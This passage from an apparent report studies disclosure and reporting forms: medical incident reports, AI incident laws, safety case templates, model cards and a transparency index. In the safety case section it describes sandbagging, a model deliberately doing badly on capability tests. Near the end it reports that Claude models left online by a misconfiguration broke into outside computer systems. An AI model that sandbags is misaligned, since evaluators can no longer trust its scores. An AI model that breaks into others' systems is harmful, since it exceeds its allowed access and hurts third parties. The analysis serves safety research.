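Croatia's regulator also scored the reports it received, and its figures show which parts of a form people complete. *Quality analysis of manufacturer's incident reports regarding medical devices* (Simunovic, Kranjcec and colleagues, 2023) examined 578 initial and 566 final reports from manufacturers. The regulator's other study examined 85 reports from health professionals, who used a shorter form.

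| Field | Manufacturers | Health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the incident | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Name of the device | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| What happened to the patient | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| Date of the incident | 70.5% | 91.8% |
| Where the device is now | 66.3% | 33.3% |
| Manufacturer's e-mail address | 84.7% | 23.5% |
| Healthcare facility's e-mail address | 43.9% | – |
| Whether similar incidents have occurred (final report) | 55.5% | – |

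Nearly everyone described the incident. For manufacturers, the assessors counted a description only if it contained enough information to classify the fault, though a classification such as "no sound" doesn't explain why the sound failed.

The fields that manufacturers completed less often would have helped the regulator investigate. Without the facility's e-mail address, it could not easily contact the people who had seen the incident. The question about similar incidents could reveal a fault that affects many patients, but manufacturers gave adequate information in little more than half of the final reports. Simunovic and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition, since manufacturers tend to treat any variation in the cause as a different kind of incident. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to define similar incidents narrowly, because a "yes" suggests that the whole product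 may be faulty. The completion rates don't show whether manufacturers were confused by the question or reluctant to answer it.

The shorter form for health professionals did not produce good reports. The assessors put 61% of them in the lowest of five categories. Nearly half had arrived on the wrong form, one meant for medicines, which lacked several of the fields in the table. Even when the regulator reduced the device's risk class to three broad groups, only 37 of the 85 reporters chose one.

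Poor reports still had some value. Of the 34 that met the legal definition of an incident, about 15% led directly to a corrective action by the manufacturer, such as a recall or a safety notice. Šimunović and colleagues argue that a report needs only enough detail to start an investigation. This is a good argument for short forms, provided that someone investigates. Manufacturers often dismissed cases without a serial or batch number, and more than half of the professionals' reports lacked one.

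A form can also steer staff towards reporting some causes over others. In *Beyond the report*, Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026) used software to sort by topic 400 incident reports from the maternity service of a UK teaching hospital, then interviewed 14 clinicians. Discrepancies in records appeared in 29% of the reports, and communication problems and patient transfer problems in 26% each. The descriptions were mostly short and focused on tasks. Beecham and colleagues think that compulsory fields and drop-down menus steered staff towards subjects like these, while staff described problems involving hierarchy or a language barrier less consistently.

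The interviews suggest that staff often left out bullying and conflict because they feared the matter would escalate, and reports were not anonymous. Some were also unsure how to record a misunderstanding with a patient who spoke little English. A simpler form might give staff an obvious place to record such misunderstandings, but it would do little for a junior midwife who wants to report a consultant. Clinicians also complained about generic replies such as "we are recruiting", and one midwife who had often suggested improvements on the form could not recall ever getting a response.

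Beecham and colleagues had no independent record of events on the wards, so they inferred the gaps from what clinicians told them. The 14 clinicians had volunteered to talk about reporting and may have been more dissatisfied than their colleagues. The conclusion about menus is therefore a reasonable interpretation rather than a measured effect, though it fits survey evidence that compulsory fields can lead people to give uninformative answers.

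Incident reports elsewhere also lack causes. For *Medication incident reporting in residential aged care facilities*, Tariq, Georgiou and Westbrook (2012) watched staff at three Australian care homes complete a form with tick boxes and space for free text. They concluded that the form's design did not help identify the root cause of a medication error. Managers then turned the forms into monthly totals for headquarters, so even a good explanation could stay in a folder at the home.

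*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that only 32% to 65% of hospital incident reports contain useful information about the working conditions behind the event. To get more detail, each nursing unit in the SAFE Loop scheme chooses one kind of medication error to focus on, and nurses learn to describe how people, equipment, the task, the surroundings and the organisation contributed to it. Investigators then interview the nurses for 10 to 15 minutes each and tell the unit what will change. Nurses welcomed the scheme in pilot tests, and a trial with 20 units is comparing it with ordinary reporting. Like NARRATE, the dictation system in Singapore, the scheme depends on someone taking the time to explain the event, and the prompts only guide what they explain.

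### Reports about AI models

For the speech model, this evidence favours a very short report from the doctor and a longer one from the developer.

| Information | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Time, model version and audio settings | The software, automatically |
| What the transcript got wrong, and what harm it could have done | The doctor, in a sentence or two |
| Anything unusual, such as a long silence or background noise | The doctor, with "not sure" as an accepted answer |
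| Likely cause, and whether similar errors have occurred | The developer's investigator, after checking the logs |

ASTER's automatic fields could not replace the doctor's sentence. A doctor has more reason to report again after getting a reply, or after seeing a warning the next time a recording has a long silence. If the doctor made the error worse by signing the transcript without reading it, the report should go to someone other than the doctor's manager.

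Incident reports from companies to governments are different because the company decides whether an event qualifies and a regulator reads the report. Three sets of rules impose deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | Deadline | What the company has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for developers of the most capable models | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model |
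| New York's RAISE Act, for large developers of such models, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The date, why the incident qualifies, and a short plain description |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, for providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of a serious incident, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A report, followed by an investigation that includes a risk assessment and corrective action |

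The two American forms are short enough that the effort should rarely keep a company from completing them. A company could write the description in an hour, and the Croatian figures suggest that nearly every report would have one. Neither form covers the cause or similar incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, also includes the chain of events, a root cause analysis, and related patterns such as near misses.

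Explaining why an incident qualifies is harder than giving its date. It also works like a filter question, because a company that decides the event falls short of the definition has nothing to report. California's definition covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, so most faults that engineers notice will fall well below it. Only 34 of 85 reports from Croatian health professionals described a reportable incident, even though their threshold was lower. They reported too much, whereas a company worried about its reputation is more likely to report too little.

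Japan has both voluntary and compulsory incident reporting. According to *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, hospital staff voluntarily report mostly minor cases with little risk of a lawsuit, while the compulsory national system covers only deaths, where the risk is high. The hospital activities associated with more reports differed between the two systems. A company reporting a critical safety incident is in much the same position as a Japanese hospital reporting a death, so the success of a 53-second form for drug reactions is a poor guide to what the company will do.

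A short deadline also limits what a report can explain, because after 72 hours a company may know what its model did but not why. The EU lets companies file an incomplete first report and a full one later, as Croatia's regulator does for medical devices. In Croatia, 58% of manufacturers' final reports were rated excellent, but 16% fell into the lowest category, compared with 4% of initial reports. The final report should give the cause, so a regulator that counted only first reports would not see how often the cause is missing.

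There is no official evidence on AI reports yet. From January 2027, California must publish annual anonymised summaries of the incidents reported to it, and New York's requirement takes effect the same month. If the summaries contain only totals, readers, like the speech team's manager, will be unable to tell whether a high number reflects more incidents or a greater willingness to report them.

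## Templates for safety cases

A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough to use before it is put into use. It is harder to write than a model card because the developer has to report the test results and also explain why they justify the conclusion. A template can save some of that work by setting out the steps of the argument.

Admitting a weakness is also riskier in a safety case. The speech-recognition model's errors on Glaswegian accents are one entry among many in a model card, but in a safety case they could defeat the main claim and delay the release. A template lowers the effort, E in the rule B > E + R, but the exposure, R, may now include the risk of a delayed release.

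### The parts of the argument

If the speech team wanted a hospital to use its model for drafting consultation notes, a very small safety case might look like this.

| Part | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | States the conclusion | The model is safe enough for drafting notes on adult patients |
| Sub-claims | Break the conclusion into points the team can check | Dangerous errors are rare, and doctors correct them before signing the note |
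| Argument | Explains why the sub-claims support the main claim | An error can harm a patient only if the model makes it and the doctor misses it |
| Evidence | Supports the sub-claims | Error rates on 500 recorded consultations, and a trial in which doctors checked transcripts with planted errors |
| Assumption | States what the argument takes for granted | The recorded patients speak like the hospital's own patients |

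The assumption matters to a hospital in Glasgow because, if the recordings came from London, the error rates could be accurate and the conclusion still wrong there. The hospital can check the assumption because the team has written it down.

Authors often draw a safety case's argument as a diagram. One common notation, Claims Arguments Evidence, has three types of element, while Goal Structuring Notation has six, including separate boxes for context and assumptions. A template supplies the claims, the links between them and empty slots for the evidence, so a team doesn't have to work out a new argument for every model.

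### A template for hacking ability

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out how a laboratory could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. They call this an inability argument because it should hold even if the model had no safeguards. They chose it because it is the simplest kind to make, but it only suits models that do badly on hacking tests. For a more capable model, the laboratory would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the model can be trusted.

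The main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the laboratory releases it. The laboratory supports this in seven steps:

1. It divides cyberattacks into known kinds, which it can test for, and new kinds, which it can't. For new kinds, it commits to watching for them after release, revising the safety case and taking the model offline if necessary.
2. It lists ways of using the model for known attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, the model might help someone without expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could. The laboratory starts with the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
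3. It chooses tasks to stand in for the attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system.
4. It sets a threshold, based on how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model.
5. It decides how to run the tests. The model might work alone, work under supervision, or act as an assistant to human volunteers.
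6. It reports the score, with an independent check for mistakes.
7. It shows that it got the model's best performance, for example by trying many prompts, adding tools and training the model further on similar tasks. It also has to rule out sandbagging, which means that the model deliberately does badly.

Only the score comes directly from a test, and its meaning depends on the other steps. For example, the threshold might be 12 of 40 puzzles because volunteers described as apprentices typically solve that many. If non-experts using the model solve 9, their score is below the threshold and the claim holds. But if the volunteers were unusually skilled and a typical apprentice would solve only 8, the same score would mean that the model raises non-experts to an apprentice's level.

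| Part of the argument | What tests or records can supply | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Possible attacks | Earlier research on attacks | Whether the laboratory has found the easiest ones |
| Puzzles | Experiments comparing puzzle scores with other tasks | Whether the puzzles predict success against real systems |
| Threshold | Volunteers' scores without the model | Whether volunteers have the skill and determination of real attackers |
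| Score | The model's results | Very little, if the laboratory ran the test correctly |
| Best performance | Prompts, transcripts and training runs | When to stop trying for a higher score |
| New kinds of attack | Plans for monitoring and emergencies | Whether the company would really withdraw a profitable model |

A laboratory that divides a claim into parts must also claim that the parts cover everything. Goemans and colleagues assume three such claims without evidence. One is true by definition, since every attack is either of a known kind or a new one. The other two could be false: that only the choice of tasks and thresholds matters in judging whether the tasks are adequate, and that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for underestimating a model. A laboratory in a hurry might copy these assumptions unchanged, as developers copy risk text between model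 cards.

The template also has places for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. Goemans and colleagues discuss eight, including the possibility that testers might choose tasks the model does badly on because the company wants to release it, and that governments might keep some methods of attack secret. An engineer may find it easier to discuss the company's commercial motives when an outsider has already included the subject in the template. But Goemans and colleagues leave the answers to several defeaters for a fuller safety case, and a candid answer about commercial motives would be among the hardest to publish.

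Some of the template's background will go out of date. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag. A laboratory would need new evidence to make the same claim about a newer model.

The template is meant as a proof of concept and doesn't guarantee safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument, in which the developer shows that a model stays below certain limits on dangerous capabilities. It cautions that such a case might not be sufficient or sound. Both are demonstrations by researchers, so they can't show how candid a company would be when filling in such a template before a release.

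*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on older safety-critical industries, where authors develop a safety case from the start of a system's design until its retirement. Goemans and colleagues built their template around the decision to deploy a model. A laboratory that first opens the template at that point will have little time to run a missing experiment or change the model.

### Why a common layout could help reviewers

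A reviewer who receives two safety cases in the same layout can compare them step by step. If one laboratory trained its model further to bring out hidden abilities and the other tried only a few prompts, the difference will be obvious. In two free-form reports, the reviewer might not notice that the second laboratory never mentioned further training.

The layout can also show where people disagree. If a reviewer accepted a laboratory's score but rejected its threshold, the two sides could discuss how to measure apprentices' skills rather than whether the model is "safe".

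People who write safety cases may also need the guidance a template gives. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists the lack of guidance on constructing effective arguments among the main criticisms of safety cases.

Britain's nuclear industry has had safety cases since 1965 but has no compulsory template for them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, but *Safety cases*, its guide for inspectors, tells them not to insist on any particular notation. A reactor and a waste store may differ too much for one layout to suit both. Large language models are more alike, so a shared template might work better for them.

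### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, probably during air-to-air refuelling, and ignited on a hot pipe.

The Nimrod already had a safety case, which was supposed to identify hazards like this. The official inquiry, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, published its report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). It found that the safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000 (quoted in *Normalisation of deviance*, London Review of Books).

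BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work. Haddon-Cave found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups.

The gaps were therefore visible to anyone who read the reports carefully. But at handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The Ministry of Defence team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Similarly, a template that exposes a missing step will protect nobody unless a reviewer looks for the gap and can refuse to approve the case.

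Haddon-Cave concluded that the people involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. A later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), said that many military safety cases followed "the same, repetitive, mechanical format" and that secretaries at consultancy firms had prepared some of them. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

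This is good evidence that an organisation can produce a long, expensive safety case without thinking seriously about safety. It is weaker evidence against templates, because so much else was wrong. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, another chapter of the review, describes years of reorganisation and a target to cut the logistics organisation's costs by 20%. The leader of the Nimrod team was preoccupied with those savings and gave the safety case less attention than it needed, which a better layout would probably not have changed.

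### Starting from the answer

*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) explains that one of Leveson's main objections is that arguing for safety encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already chosen. An engineer who starts with "The model is safe enough" will tend to collect successful tests and discount the others.

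A template could make this bias worse by printing the conclusion at the top before anyone has run a test. Haddon-Cave gave a similar warning about Goal Structuring Notation, where the author sets out to show that the equipment is safe and may let that goal drive the logic. But a template also limits the author's choices. In a free-form argument, a biased author can leave out the step about getting the model's best performance. With the cyber template, the author would have to leave a visible gap or write something misleading. The bias is more likely to remain in matters of judgement, such as which puzzles to use.

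Other safety researchers support Leveson's objection. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, including the claim that people write them only at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

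Leveson (2014) argued on a mailing list that a developer who follows a required process avoids the problem, because the developer doesn't choose which information to give the regulator. This is a reasonable argument for requiring developers to run particular tests and report all the results. It would be harder to apply to the cyber template, where somebody still has to decide which attacks matter and which puzzles resemble them.

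### Errors in real safety arguments

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in three published safety cases. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, noted anything that seemed fallacious and then agreed on a final list.

| Safety case | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Found by both | Total |
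|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing air traffic across Europe | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common problem in the aircraft-distance case was evidence that did not support the claim. For example, the case included four reasons for believing that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. Three were only that someone had specified parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training would work. An AI laboratory would make the same mistake if it cited a written testing policy as evidence that its tests were good.

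The total of 29 makes the argument look worse than it was, because about half of the fallacies were repetitions of a single inference. Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few instances, which explains part of the disagreement between the reviewers. The repetition should still concern anyone who writes templates, because a bad inference in a popular template could end up in every safety case based on it.

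The two reviewers disagreed about the repeated inference and about which passages in the aircraft-distance case were ambiguous or misleading. Each marked two passages, and they chose different ones, so a single reviewer may miss many of the problems in a case.

The waste-storage case, which was written as bulleted text, did best. For the two air traffic cases, the reviewers read only the parts in Goal Structuring Notation. Three cases are far too few to conclude that text is better than diagrams, particularly as the air traffic cases were preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues also chose cases that people without specialist knowledge could follow, and they assessed the reasoning, not whether the aircraft or the waste would be safe.

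Greenwell and colleagues' list of fallacies gives reviewers limited help in judging candour. It includes ignoring available evidence against a claim, but a reviewer has to know about that evidence to notice that it is missing. They also left out fallacies that involve deliberate deception, because they assumed safety arguments would not contain it.

### Review, recorded doubts and upkeep

In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson agrees that confirmation bias is important and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so rigorously. Wilkinson has a stake in the argument because he helped to develop Britain's offshore rules, but the Nimrod case, in which the independent adviser had not read the reports, supports his point about challenge. Many AI safety cases already lack an outside reviewer, and the shortage of reviewers may get worse if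 templates allow laboratories to write more safety cases. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues note that human review is slow and needs expensive expertise, and suggest using software to help find fallacies.

A template can also require authors to record evidence against their own claim. ONR expects nuclear operators to identify weaknesses in the design and the safety case, along with measures they have taken or could have taken. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" so that authors would focus on managing risks instead of assuming safety. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* argues that authors should ask why a system might be unsafe. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies doubts about real cases, which could give template writers better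 questions to include.

Laboratories could easily fill a section headed "Doubts" with boilerplate such as "Tests may not reflect real-world use." A more specific request would be harder to evade, such as a requirement to list and explain every test in which the model scored above the threshold, including tests the laboratory later judged faulty. A laboratory could still leave out a result, but a reviewer with access to the test records could find the omission.

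Safety cases also become outdated. ONR expects operators to revise them when a plant changes and to review them fully at least every ten years. That interval would be far too long for AI, partly because a safety case can become wrong while the model stays the same. If someone discovers a way to get much better performance from similar models, the old score no longer shows the model's limit. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that laboratories monitor public leaderboards for new techniques, and their template includes a procedure for revising the case. Monitoring and revision add work after release, when a team may already have moved on to its next model.

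### How little anyone has measured

Controlled comparisons of safety cases written with and without a template are hard to find. Even the value of safety cases as a whole is uncertain. Habli and colleagues point out that researchers have not established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there have been few rigorous studies of safety cases. Major accidents are rare, and a regulator that introduces safety cases usually changes other things too, so it is hard to tell from accident figures whether safety cases work.

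Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety-case rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. This suggests that having to build an argument can make people notice problems. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and it studied the duty to produce a safety case, not the use of a template. A team that only fills in a few blanks in a finished argument may do less of the thinking that those companies found useful.

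An argument can look more precise without being more reliable. Goemans and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give each claim a probability and combine these into an overall level of confidence. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that such calculations give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. The cyber template is also an untested example of what could work.

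Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with or without their list. Those trials would show whether the list helps reviewers, but not whether a template makes authors more candid.

A language model can now fill every slot of a safety case template with fluent text. If it fills an empty slot with a general statement about good testing practice, the reviewer has to read closely to discover that the team has no evidence. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects operators to disclose where they have used AI to draft a safety case or compile its arguments, and to make sure the material is fit for purpose.

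Researchers could adapt the experiment suggested for drafted model cards to safety cases. They would give teams a test result that contradicts the case's main claim, then compare how many teams report it when they write without a template, fill in a blank template, or edit a machine-drafted case.

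## What disclosure costs and earns the discloser

Even if software automatically added the error rate for Glaswegian accents to the card, the speech-recognition team could delete it before publication. Whether the team keeps the figure depends on the other two terms in the rule B > E + R, which are how much it fears losing customers, helping competitors or being sued (R) and what it expects to gain from being open (B).

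### Higher scores, fewer warnings

A developer who has tested a model should find it easier to describe its faults. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined whether developers on Hugging Face who reported test results were also more likely to document risks. Their main analysis covered 7,092 models from June 2024 whose size and training data were public. About 23% of the model cards reported test results and 8% documented risks. After adjusting for factors such as the model's size, age and popularity, the researchers found that the odds of documenting risks were about 2.5 times as high among developers who reported test results as among those who didn't.

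Testing may make developers aware of risks, or conscientious developers may be more likely both to test their models and to document risks. The carbon emissions figures support the second explanation, because developers who reported emissions had almost nine times the odds of documenting risks, and measuring a model's electricity use doesn't reveal its biases.

Of these models, 789 were also on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models by their average score on six standard tests of subjects such as school science, common sense and arithmetic. Only 8.7% of their cards documented risks, and the cards of higher-scoring models were less likely to do so. When a model's score was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely the scores were spread), the odds that its card documented risks were 53% lower. For a card with an average chance of documenting risks, that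 would lower the chance from 8.7% to about 4%.

Companies on the leaderboard were also less likely to document risks. The larger group of models showed no clear difference between companies and other developers. Chakraborti and colleagues had suggested that companies might be more thorough, to satisfy regulators and avoid liability.

A developer near the top of a ranking has more users to lose by admitting a fault. Some developers may instead have treated the score as all the evaluation their model needed and never looked for risks. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't know what the developers knew. The result is also tentative, since only about 70 of the 789 cards documented risks. Still, the best performers had the same template as everyone else and presumably at least as much skill, so difficulty with the template probably isn't why they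 left risks out.

Chakraborti and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the 456,545 usable models in their study had any documentation of risks. They removed placeholder text and counted a missing card as a failure to document risks. Rao and colleagues found a risk heading on 14% of cards a month later, but they counted headings with only placeholder text below them and left out models with no card. The two teams' counts are much closer than their percentages. The 2.2% is about 10,000 models, and work on the related catalogue of risks found 9,668 cards that stated any risk. The samples differed, so the near match is partly luck.

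### What a candid sentence can cost

The legal risk is easiest to see with training data, because each dataset a developer names gives copyright owners another place to look for their work. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites the case in its account of how companies' data sources are changing. Chakraborti and colleagues describe companies that promote a model as open source after releasing only its code or its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Such companies may withhold the training data to protect intellectual property or for security.

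Chae and colleagues point out that developers also rarely disclose when a model was trained on the output of other models. If another company's terms forbid such training, a developer who described the training data accurately would be admitting a breach. Without that disclosure, users can't tell whether the model's behavior, such as which requests it refuses, came from another model.

Liability for a model's failures can encourage or discourage disclosure. If the speech team warns a hospital about Glaswegian accents and a wrong transcript later harms a patient, the company can point to the warning in its defence, but the patient's lawyer can use it to argue that the company knew about the fault when it sold the model. With a general disclaimer, the company gets some of the same protection while admitting less, which may help explain why disclaimers are so common on the most popular models'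 cards.

In a company, several people may edit a sentence before publication. The team's sentence about accents might change like this.

| Who has the draft | The sentence | Why they changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | "The model gets one word in three wrong for speakers with strong Glaswegian accents." | |
| Lawyer | "The model may be less accurate for some regional accents." | An exact figure could show what the company knew |
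| Communications staff | "Accuracy may vary with accent, background noise and recording quality." | A warning only about accents draws attention to them |

The result is boilerplate, although nobody has written anything false and each change is easy to defend. Neither the lawyer nor the communications staff had a reason to put the figure back. A prompt or a drafting tool might have helped the engineer write the first version, but it doesn't influence the other two. Researchers who study published cards can't detect this kind of editing because they have only the last version.

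A company may also choose the least damaging of several true explanations. During security tests, a misconfiguration left Claude models connected to the internet, and they broke into outside computer systems. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had the wrong goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports criticism of this letter by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who noted that the company later walked it back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter was specific and partly right, since the misconfiguration was real, but Anthropic's own researchers later judged that the models had also behaved badly by discounting signs that the systems were real.

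### What 42 better cards earned

Disclosure can also bring rewards. On Hugging Face, a better model card might attract users. Liang and colleagues tested this with the 42 cards that a Hugging Face employee wrote for their study. The cards were for models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded and previously had either no card or one of at most 100 words. For comparison, the researchers randomly picked 92 similar models and left their cards unchanged.

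The employee uploaded the new cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. The researchers measured how average weekly downloads changed between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, then compared this with the change for the other models. Anything that affected every model equally, such as a general rise in traffic, should cancel out.

| | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | Change for comparison models |
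|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% (range −1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% (range +10.6% to +47.5%) | No clear change |

The ranges show how large or small the true change could plausibly be. Only the second batch gained compared with the other models, and it gained a lot. Averaged over all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12%, but 16 models accounted for nearly all of the increase.

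Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were choosing models. This isn't very convincing, since the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving. Chance is at least as good an explanation. With so few models, one or two that suddenly became popular could have changed the average. The researchers call for larger randomised studies.

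Even if the 29% increase in downloads is right, it reflects the effect of a fuller card, not of admitting faults. The new cards were long and added to models that had very little documentation before, so users may have come for the instructions or the description of the model's purpose. The employee was also writing about other people's models and had no users to lose. Nobody knows how downloads would have changed if a card had said that the model got one word in three wrong for some speakers.

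Researchers could use the same method to test how reporting a failure affects downloads. They could write two full cards for each of several hundred models, identical except that one reports a known failure in detail, and randomly choose which to publish. If downloads fell only slightly, developers would have good evidence that they were overestimating how much reporting failures hurts them. If downloads fell sharply, a site would have to reward candid cards to get them, for example by ranking those models higher in its search results.

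Chae and colleagues found almost no link between a model's downloads and how much safety information its card included, so there is little sign yet that users reward warnings.

### Three editions of a company index

Large companies have staff to write documents, so the effort should matter less to them than to a volunteer. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored such companies out of 100 in three editions, and its method changed over those editions.

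| Edition | How the researchers got the information | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | They searched public sources on 10 companies | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 companies submitted reports, answering the same 100 questions | 58 |
| 2025 | Seven companies submitted reports and the researchers gathered information on six others, with revised questions | 40.7 |

The rise in 2024 looks like a success for a standard form, which let companies answer each question in one place instead of hoping that researchers would find the right web page. Much of the rise came from new disclosures, as companies published information for the first time on an average of 16.6 questions each.

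But other things changed besides the form. The first edition had ranked the companies publicly and attracted press coverage, and in 2024 the researchers spent several months discussing the answers with many of them before publishing the scores. Some of the new information was also easy to give. For example, several companies clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data, or explained how they enforced their rules for users. Others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used, which is more useful to a competitor.

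An easier form does not seem to have been enough, because scores fell in 2025 even though the researchers again invited companies to submit reports. New companies explain only part of the fall, since six companies that had taken part before lost an average of 15.5 points on the revised questions. Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14, although both submitted reports. Anthropic, which did not submit one, lost five. It also gave enough information on all but two of the questions that OpenAI did, the exceptions being rewards for finding flaws and the deletion of users' data.

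Companies sometimes stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions from training its model. In 2025 it disclosed none of them, although it was still one of the three highest scorers. The company had answered these questions before, so an unfamiliar form probably doesn't explain the change, but it may not have measured the same things for its newer model.

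Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher on average. The researchers concluded that scores depend heavily on how much effort a company chooses to make, and that the differences between companies reflected the priority each gave to transparency more than any pressure they all faced. IBM scored 95 and disclosed six things that no other company did, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Since IBM could answer nearly every question, the other companies could probably answer many more than they do.

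Five of the best-known developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. In the rule, B is large for the first few answers and then shrinks, while R grows as the remaining questions become more awkward to answer.

Customers may be able to give companies a reason to disclose more. If a hospital refused to buy a speech recogniser without error rates for local accents, a developer that withheld them would lose the sale. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask for documents before they sign a contract. With only 13 companies, though, the link between selling to businesses and scoring high could come from the habits of those three.

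No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. Measuring the overlap takes work, and a company that reports a large overlap casts doubt on its own best results.

### Forms with the law behind them

A legal duty to disclose makes it riskier for developers to stay silent. The EU and California have both introduced standard disclosures for developers, but the two have different readers.

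| Disclosure | Main readers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | The EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build on the model | The model's design, uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use |
| EU training-data summary | The public | The main sources of data, including large public datasets and the most heavily used websites |
| California's AB 2013 | The public | A high-level summary of the datasets, including their sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material |

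A company that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models can use the code's Model Documentation Form to meet its duties under the AI Act, but it doesn't have to publish its answers. The training-data summary is compulsory and public. Its template requires a large company to list the top 10% of the internet domains it collected data from, ranked by amount of content. The vendor that described its sources as "diverse, open-source datasets" would have to name some websites, so this requirement is much harder to satisfy with boilerplate than a box headed "Training data".

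AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, leaves more room for general answers. For example, a company has to state the number of data points in its datasets, but it can answer in "general ranges", and a wide enough range would fit many models. But the law makes it harder to skip a subject altogether, because a reader can check a company's page against the list of required items.

The 2025 index offers only a little evidence on what these rules achieve. Companies that had signed the EU's code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about things like usage policies. They were not clearly more open about training data, which both public summaries cover. But the researchers had finalized the scores by October 2025, before AB 2013 took effect and only a few months after the EU released its two forms. Careful companies may also have been more willing to sign,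 which could explain some of the difference in scores.

A fair test would be to compare each company's published summary with its confidential documentation, if the AI Office requested that documentation. If the confidential version named datasets that the public one described only as "publicly available text", the company evidently had the information, so the effort of finding it was not what kept it out of the summary. Researchers outside the AI Office could still check the public summaries for wording that would fit several companies.

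Even a specific, truthful summary would leave out much of what the Glasgow call centre needs. It might show that the speech model was trained on London radio programmes, which would be a useful hint, but the training-data rules don't require the team to say how many words the model gets wrong.

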